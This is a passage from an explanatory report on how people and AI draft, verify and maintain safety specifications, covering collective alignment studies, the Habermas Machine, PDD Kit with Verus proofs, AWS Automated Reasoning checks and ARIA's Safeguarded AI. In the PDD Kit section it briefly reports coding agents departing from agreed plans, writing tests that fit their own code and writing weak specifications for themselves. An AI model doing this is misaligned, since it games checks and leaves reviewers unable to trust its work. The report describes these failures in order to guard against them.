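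For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of several sensitive prompts and explained their choices. GPT-5 Thinking ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec and agreed with the participants about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political, sexual and graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

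The 80% figure is hard to interpret because GPT-5's earlier training included data on human preferences, so it might have agreed with people even where the Model Spec gave no guidance. OpenAI acknowledges this influence. Having the model rank the answers again without the Model Spec would help show how much of the agreement came from the document.

OpenAI then tried two ways of turning the disagreements into rules. In one, a model proposed changes and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher proposed changes and a model checked whether the participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher inferred from one conversation that people would want a chatbot to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, an inference the automated method missed. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some proposals and rejected or postponed others. *Our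 approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as one of the public feedback mechanisms the company is investing in.

| Project | What the model did | Did people recognise their views in the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Learned from the finished rules | In a later rerun by others, people felt less well represented than with the moral graph |
| Moral graph | Interviewed people, drafted values cards and wrote stories to compare them | 89% felt well represented |
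| Habermas Machine | Drafted and revised statements and predicted people's rankings | Groups preferred statements that took their criticisms into account |
| Collective alignment | Ranked answers, proposed rule changes and checked a researcher's proposals | OpenAI did not ask participants about the final proposals |

### Does model mediation make a specification more legitimate?

The main argument for using a model is that public consultation is slow. Tessler and colleagues describe how patients, doctors and others in the United States renegotiated the rules for allocating donated kidneys. They produced a widely praised formula with ten variables, but it took 20 years. A model can draft a common statement in seconds and can read thousands of opinions. Some people may also speak more freely in private, as with interviewing bots.

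People still have to read and write, however, and *Habermolt* (2026) argues that their limited attention is now the bottleneck. It explores AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. This would save time, but the representatives would have the same problem as simulated stakeholders, which tend to be more agreeable than the people they represent.

Critics doubt that agreement is the right goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with deliberation, in which people should be free to reason without being steered towards agreement. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) adds that the Habermas Machine does not inform its participants. If they disagree because someone has the facts wrong, it may find wording that suits everyone without correcting the mistake.

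Vague wording is a particular danger in a safety specification because people may all endorse the same sentence but read it differently. Klingefjord and colleagues criticise the public constitution for principles such as choosing the response with "the most good qualities". The operator and the neighbours could both approve a rule that leaks must be "as rare as reasonably possible" and still differ by a factor of ten on how often it allows leaks. Asking both to judge the same few cases would expose the difference.

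The evidence on minority views is mixed. Tessler and colleagues report that the Habermas Machine's first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, and that the revised statements gave minorities extra weight. But in the 2024 experiments, support for the majority position also grew during deliberation. A statement can therefore include an objection while the people who raised the objection move towards the majority. Either good arguments or the polished text may have persuaded them.

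Better writing may also partly explain why participants preferred the machine's statements to the human mediators'. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view, but no better at including the minority's view or summarising the opinions fairly. The machine's statements were also longer, at about 126 words against 105, but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers controlled for length.

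The model that predicts people's rankings may also be less accurate for those who write in non-standard English, Tessler and colleagues warn, so their predicted votes could count for the wrong drafts. They suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions. Other people may not take part at all. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation run with AI, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. A specification drawn from such a deliberation could therefore lack the views of those most worried about AI.

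Objections are easier to lose in larger groups. To include 1,000 residents, Tessler and colleagues propose 100 virtual tables of ten people. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among groups of ten tables, and finally among the ten groups. Participants could inspect the statements at every level. But if 10% of residents share an objection and are spread evenly, each table has one of them. All 100 tables could drop the objection as one person's view, and nothing at the final stage would show that 100 people had raised it. A safety project should pass objections up separately and count them before any merging.

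Asking people whether they feel represented is a weak test of whether their views survived. In the moral graph study, the 89% who felt well represented had helped to write their own cards, and might have felt that way however the graph later used the cards. A Habermas Machine experiment with 245 people was a better test. After everyone had written criticisms, the groups ranked revised statements from a version of the machine that had received the criticisms above statements from a version that had not, so the criticisms improved the text in their view. But a group's ranking can hide one member's dissatisfaction. A stricter test would be to delete one person's objection from the final specification and see whether that person notices.

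## Complete workflows, from first conversation to approved specification

A complete workflow has to combine interviews, translation, checks and approvals, and someone has to decide what people approve and when. Galois' *Generative AI for Specifications*, from the GPT-4 era, sketches an early design. A model drafts several candidate specifications from the available documents and code, and a separate program checks them for problems such as contradictions. The designer chooses between proposed changes or answers questions in ordinary English, without seeing the model's raw output. Newer systems follow much the same plan and differ most in what they show people for approval.

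### One rule through PDD Kit

PDD Kit is a prototype for "proof-driven development" (PDD) from GitHub Next (GitHub's research group) and Microsoft Research. *PDD Kit* (Lavaee, Philipose and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that a coding agent can deliver a feature of tens or hundreds of thousands of lines in one session, which nobody can review properly. The agent may depart from the agreed plan without anyone noticing, and the tests it writes tend to fit the code it wrote. PDD Kit therefore has people review what the software should do, and uses a proof checker and tests to check the code.

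One of their examples is the rule "Only admin accounts get admin tokens." A token is a piece of data that a website gives to someone who has logged in. An admin token might let its holder delete other people's accounts. The following walk-through uses PDD Kit's steps, but the questions and code are invented.

The team first states the rule in plain English in Chopin, a shared document in which people and agents plan together. In *Chopin*, Cieślak and Appleton (2026) say they built it because most planning tools give one developer a finished plan, perhaps 3,000 words long, to approve or reject. Even a developer who has answered 37 questions along the way can't be sure the plan reflects all the answers, and no single developer knows everything that matters about a product.

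PDD Kit then reads the existing code and generates the questions a careful reviewer would ask. It presents choices to the team as "decision cards". For the token rule, one card might cover whether an admin may also log in with an ordinary token for everyday work, and another might cover what happens to an admin token when its owner stops being an admin.

The answers go into a document called the intent artifact. The team also marks which parts of the system must be assumed correct for the proof to hold. Two reviewers must approve the result. The second may catch errors the first misses, but will do so less often if they planned the rule together and share a misreading.

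Next, the parts of the intent that can be formalised become clauses in Verus, a language for proving things about programs written in Rust. A `requires` clause states what must be true before a function runs, and an `ensures` clause states what must be true afterwards. For the token rule, the code might begin:

```
fn issue_token(account: &Account) -> (token: Token)
    ensures token.is_admin ==> account.is_admin
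```

Here an admin token implies an admin account. A model could easily write the arrow the other way round, and the result would look almost the same:

| Account | Token it receives | If admin token, then admin account | If admin account, then admin token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | Allowed | Allowed |
| Ordinary | Admin | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Admin | Ordinary | Allowed | Forbidden |
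| Admin | Admin | Allowed | Allowed |

The rule is supposed to prevent the security hole in the second row, but the reversed clause allows it. The third row is the case covered by the first decision card. If the team wants every admin to get an admin token, the clause needs to state the implication in both directions.

Verus then checks the agent's code against the clause for every possible input. If the agent's code gave an admin token to any account whose name begins with "admin", Verus would reject it, whereas a test would catch the mistake only if its author had thought of such a name. PDD Kit relies on tests where a proof isn't possible, such as for another company's cryptography library. If that library let an attacker forge tokens, the proof about `issue_token` would still be valid.

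A language model also reviews the work for gaps, which go back to the coding agent. Contradictions in the specification go back to the team to resolve. Suppose another rule gives every support engineer an admin token on the first day, but new accounts become admin accounts only after a background check. No program can obey both rules. An agent left to itself might give new accounts admin status a week early, so it matters that people make the choice. The team receives the finished code with a "receipt", and each result is labelled as resting on a proof or on tests.

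The workflow is weakest between the approval and the proof. The two reviewers approve the intent before the formal clauses exist, and Lavaee and colleagues stress that users need no background in formal methods. If the model reversed the implication in a clause, Verus might prove the wrong rule. Lavaee and colleagues use the term "vibe verification" for models writing weak specifications for themselves, and the gap review may catch some of these. Another precaution would be to ask the reviewers about concrete cases generated from the clause, such as an ordinary account that receives an admin token.

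So far the evidence is one trial. According to Le Fil IA's *Vérification formelle d'applications web full-stack écrites par des agents, avec PDD Kit* (2026), an AI-written summary of a Microsoft Research post, the team used PDD Kit on the login code of Pet Store, a demonstration shop. The verification exposed existing bugs, and the developer reviewed only the intent. This shows that the process can work on a small, well-understood component, but not how often the approved intent was wrong or whether the team saved time. Lavaee and colleagues say that their diagram comparing the hours people spend with and without PDD Kit is illustrative.

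### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells a tool that checks an AI assistant's answers against logical rules. A company uploads a document, such as a staff handbook, and language models turn it into those rules. *VERAFI* (2025), a paper on AI agents in finance, traces the method to research by Bayless and colleagues, in which a model writes each rule both as a formula and in ordinary language.

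AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives this example of a rule:

`(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)`

One example rule, written in English, is that full-time employees who have worked for more than 12 months are eligible for parental leave. Suppose an employee writes that they are full-time and have been there for 18 months, and the assistant replies that they are eligible. Language models translate this exchange into `isFullTime = true`, `tenureMonths = 18` and `eligibleForParentalLeave = true`. A solver then returns "valid" because the reply follows from the rule.

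The arrow runs only one way, so the rule covers only employees who meet both conditions. If the assistant promises leave to someone who has been there for six months, this rule alone makes the solver return "satisfiable", meaning that the claim could be true or false, rather than "invalid". If the handbook meant that *only* employees who meet both conditions are eligible, the policy needs a second rule. AWS suggests rewriting a "satisfiable" answer, asking the user for more information, or sending the answer with a caveat, so a wrong promise could still reach the employee.

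Experts have two ways to find such mistakes before the company uses the rules. The first is a fidelity report, which AWS designed for people who can't read logic. It breaks the handbook into numbered statements and links each rule and variable to the statements that support it. It also scores, from 0 to 1, how much of the document the rules represent (coverage) and how faithfully they represent it (accuracy). Both scores compare the rules with the document, so they can't reveal an exception that the personnel department always grants but never wrote down.

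The second is to judge cases. The tool generates scenarios from the rules, and the expert marks each one as possible or impossible. A scenario in which someone with six months' service is eligible would expose the missing rule. The expert can explain the problem in ordinary English, and the tool uses the explanation to update the rules. AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), which announced the tool's general release, recommends starting with these scenarios and then writing tests by hand. The company can save the tests and rerun them after every change.

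Experts also have to describe the variables well, which AWS calls the most important factor in accurate translation. If the description of `tenureMonths` is only "how long the employee has worked", the models may fail to turn "two years" into 24. A better description gives the unit, the conversion and the value for a new employee.

Once the assistant is in use, several models translate each exchange independently. The tool's confidence score is the share of models whose translations mean the same thing. If two of three models agree, the score is about 0.67, which meets a threshold of 0.5 but not one of 0.9. Below the threshold, the tool reports an ambiguity, with up to two competing readings and scenarios that show how they differ. Models often make the same mistakes, so a score of 1 does not mean that the translation is right.

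AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* also warns that a "valid" result covers only what the variables capture. For example, the tool might accept "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note" if no variable records whether the note is fake. The tool also doesn't block anything itself. It returns its findings, and the company's own software has to decide whether to send the answer.

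### What "up to 99%" measures

AWS advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy" but gives no definition, test data or method for the figure. It most naturally means that, under the best conditions tested, the tool judged 99% of answers correctly against a given set of rules. The solver is mathematically sound, so the errors would come mainly from translation.

The figure's meaning could depend partly on how the test treats ambiguous cases. If the tool gave no verdict on 400 of 1,000 answers and got 594 of the other 600 right, it would be 99% accurate on the answers it judged, but it would have judged only 59% of all 1,000 correctly.

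Interpreting the tool's accuracy also requires knowing how many of the assistant's answers were wrong to begin with. If 20 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and the tool's only mistakes are passing ten of those as valid, it is 99% accurate but misses half of the errors. A useful independent test would report missed errors, false alarms and undecided cases separately.

On any of these readings, the figure doesn't measure whether the rules match what the company's experts meant. If the handbook is out of date, a perfect checker will approve out-of-date answers. The announcement also describes work with the consultancy PwC on plans for power cuts. It quotes a PwC executive who calls the tool a breakthrough, but PwC helped launch the tool, and the announcement reports no measured results from that work.

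### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The British programme Safeguarded AI began in 2024 with the aim of building international agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a mathematically verified "gatekeeper". In the May 2026 thesis, Ammann writes that such agreement has become less likely and that AI has advanced faster than expected. The programme moved £18 million from training models to tools for modelling and verification, and now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. It is due to end in late 2027.

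The strand closest to this subject, TA1.3, deals with how people and AI write and review specifications together. Ammann lists what the strand would like to see developed:

- For authoring, tools would let people and AI move back and forth between informal descriptions, diagrams and formal models.
- For elicitation, they would help stakeholders put their goals and assumptions into words, even when the knowledge is tacit or spread over several people.
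- For auditing, they would show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.
- For monitoring, they would compare what happens in operation with the mathematical model of the environment.

The last of these could help with false assumptions like the one at Warsaw. A monitor on the A320 fleet could have reported every landing in which one main landing gear leg touched down well before the other. It would not have helped flight 2904 in the nine critical seconds, but reports from earlier, harmless landings might have shown the engineers that their assumption was false.

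The programme also aims to express richer specifications, such as a limit on how much an AI may increase the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. For an AI that runs part of a power grid, the experts would then have to agree on what "doing nothing" means, which could be leaving control to the old software, to human operators, or to no one.

All of this describes aims. HASH, the company that leads TA1.3, says the most about practice. It builds software that combines a firm's data and documents into a model of how the firm works. Its founder, Vilkinsons (2026), writes in a company post that HASH is working with firms on chemical and medicine supply chains. Its tools include Brunch, for writing and auditing formal models, and Petrinaut, an editor and simulator for Petri nets. A Petri net is a diagram in which markers move between places according to fixed rules, and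 it suits processes in which many things happen at once.

In ARIA's *HASH* (2026), an interview, Vilkinsons says that most of the important things in these problems "tend to be unstated". Company data is messy and often leaves out the decisions that shape how the system works. People draw a supply chain as ten steps, but it may have 50 steps, 20 branches and several procedures for escalating problems. Building a realistic simulation in which to test an AI requires the experts who know these details. Ciaran Morinan, HASH's chief technology officer, says colleagues can take a long time to discover that they mean completely different things by "model" or "specification".

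An invented case shows how a simulation might draw out this knowledge. A warehouse's official chart for vaccines is "receive, check temperature, store". A simulated shipment arrives slightly too warm on a Sunday, and the marker stops because the chart has no step for this. The manager explains that the quality officer normally decides by phone but doesn't work on Sundays, so the staff put the boxes in a separate fridge until Monday. The manager hadn't mentioned the fridge before because nobody had asked about a warm delivery at a weekend.

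HASH sells a way of capturing this knowledge, so it has an interest in saying that the knowledge is hard to capture, but the claim fits the evidence from interviews and accidents. Vilkinsons says in the same interview that people currently lack good ways to draw out such knowledge, and that the goal for the coming year is to move from technical foundations to real applications. HASH hopes to offer probabilistic proofs of safety. It is still unknown whether its tools solve the problem, and neither the interview nor the post reports a trial in which experts wrote better specifications with the tools than without them.

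### Keeping an approved specification current

An approved rule can become wrong when circumstances change, even if everyone did their job. Each rule therefore needs a recorded source, an owner and a trigger for review. For the drug pump, the rule about critical drugs might have the nurse's interview and the pharmacist's list as its sources, and the pharmacist as its owner. The triggers could be a change to the list, a new type of pump, or any incident report that mentions air in the line. A later engineer who finds an odd exception needs the source to tell whether it is a mistake, and the owner's name to know whom to ask.

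Linking requirements to tests is not enough, because the links don't show whether a test checks the current version of its requirement. *Who Keeps the Spec Honest?* (Eisele, 2026) describes an experiment in which a coding assistant, IBM Bob, worked on the rules for an online shopping cart. The design changed from 30 days to 90, but the code still used 30, all the old tests passed, and every requirement was still linked to its tests by its number.

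A team can guard against this by writing a test that should fail until the code is updated. If a rule has really changed, the old and new versions must treat at least one case differently. Suppose the rule sets how long the shop keeps an abandoned cart. A 60-day-old cart should be deleted under the old rule and kept under the new one. The owner can confirm that case, and the team can add it as a test before anyone touches the code. If the test passes straight away, either the code had already changed or the test doesn't check what the team thinks it does.

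Formal proof doesn't remove this problem, but it changes where the problem occurs. Eisele also tried two formal tools on a small Java program that reserves stock. A model checker found a sequence in which two customers could both reserve the last item, and a separate proof confirmed the arithmetic. Neither showed that the Java code matched the formal description, so Eisele still needed tests and a review of that connection. Verus, which PDD Kit uses, checks the code itself. If a team changed a clause from 30 days to 90, Verus would reject the old code. But if someone changed only the English intent, the old proof would still pass. Amazon's tool has a similar weakness. A company deploys a numbered version of its rules that nobody can edit. This prevents accidental changes, but if the handbook changes, the tool keeps applying the old rules until someone builds a new version.

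Reviewers need to see what a change does, and a model's summary is unreliable. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, found that language models fluently explain rules about who may access a cloud system but can't reason about them precisely enough. Their tool, PolicySummarizer, works out exactly which requests are permitted, has a model simplify the description, and counts requests to measure how closely the two versions match. If the match is too poor, it shows the exact version. In a user study, people's accuracy in reviewing policy changes rose from 39% to 93% on the hardest part of the task. This gain is much larger than most attempts to help reviewers have achieved, but it comes from one kind of rule and the part of the task where people had the most room to improve.

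In *The Expert Validation Framework (EVF)*, Gren and Dobslaw (2026) propose giving each field of knowledge an owner, a named expert who writes the specification, judges the tests and keeps checking the system after release. Technical staff can't overrule the expert on what is correct in that field. The expert and the AI typically go through three to five rounds of questions and corrections before release, and every fault found afterwards becomes a new test. Gren and Dobslaw have run only early trials and report no measurements. They found that senior experts often interpreted the same company policy differently, and that many experts couldn't manage tests or versions without help.

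### Approval, evidence and correction

| Workflow | Who approves | What stays on record | When a rule proves wrong in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDD Kit | Two reviewers approve the intent | The intent document, the proof and the test results | The team revises the intent, and the tool repeats the proof |
| Automated Reasoning checks | The company's experts review rules and scenarios | Links to the source document, saved tests and numbered versions | Someone edits the draft, reruns the tests and deploys a new version |
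| Safeguarded AI (aims) | Still a research question, with a role for the affected public | A full history of changes, including abandoned ones | Monitoring reports events that conflict with the model |
| Expert Validation Framework | A named expert for each field | The expert's tests and the maintained documents | The fault becomes a test, and the expert revises the specification |

Amazon's tool keeps the best record of where each rule came from, because it links rules to individual sentences. PDD Kit gives the strongest assurance that the software follows the rules. A safety project would benefit from both, along with the interview notes and the cases that people judged, since a link to a handbook sentence is little help in tracing an exception that a nurse recalled from memory.

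In the first two workflows, the organisation that builds or buys the system also chooses who approves it. That is reasonable for login tokens, but for a drug pump or a chemical plant it leaves out the patients and neighbours who bear the risk, unless a regulator or a public process gives them a say.

None of the four corrects a rule instantly, so a project has to decide who may act in the meantime. A common-sense arrangement is to let one person tighten a rule at once but require full approval to loosen it. This can still fail if, after an incident with air in the line, a manager orders every pump to stop at the first bubble and so removes the exception that keeps patients on noradrenaline alive. The rule's owner should therefore be reachable at night.
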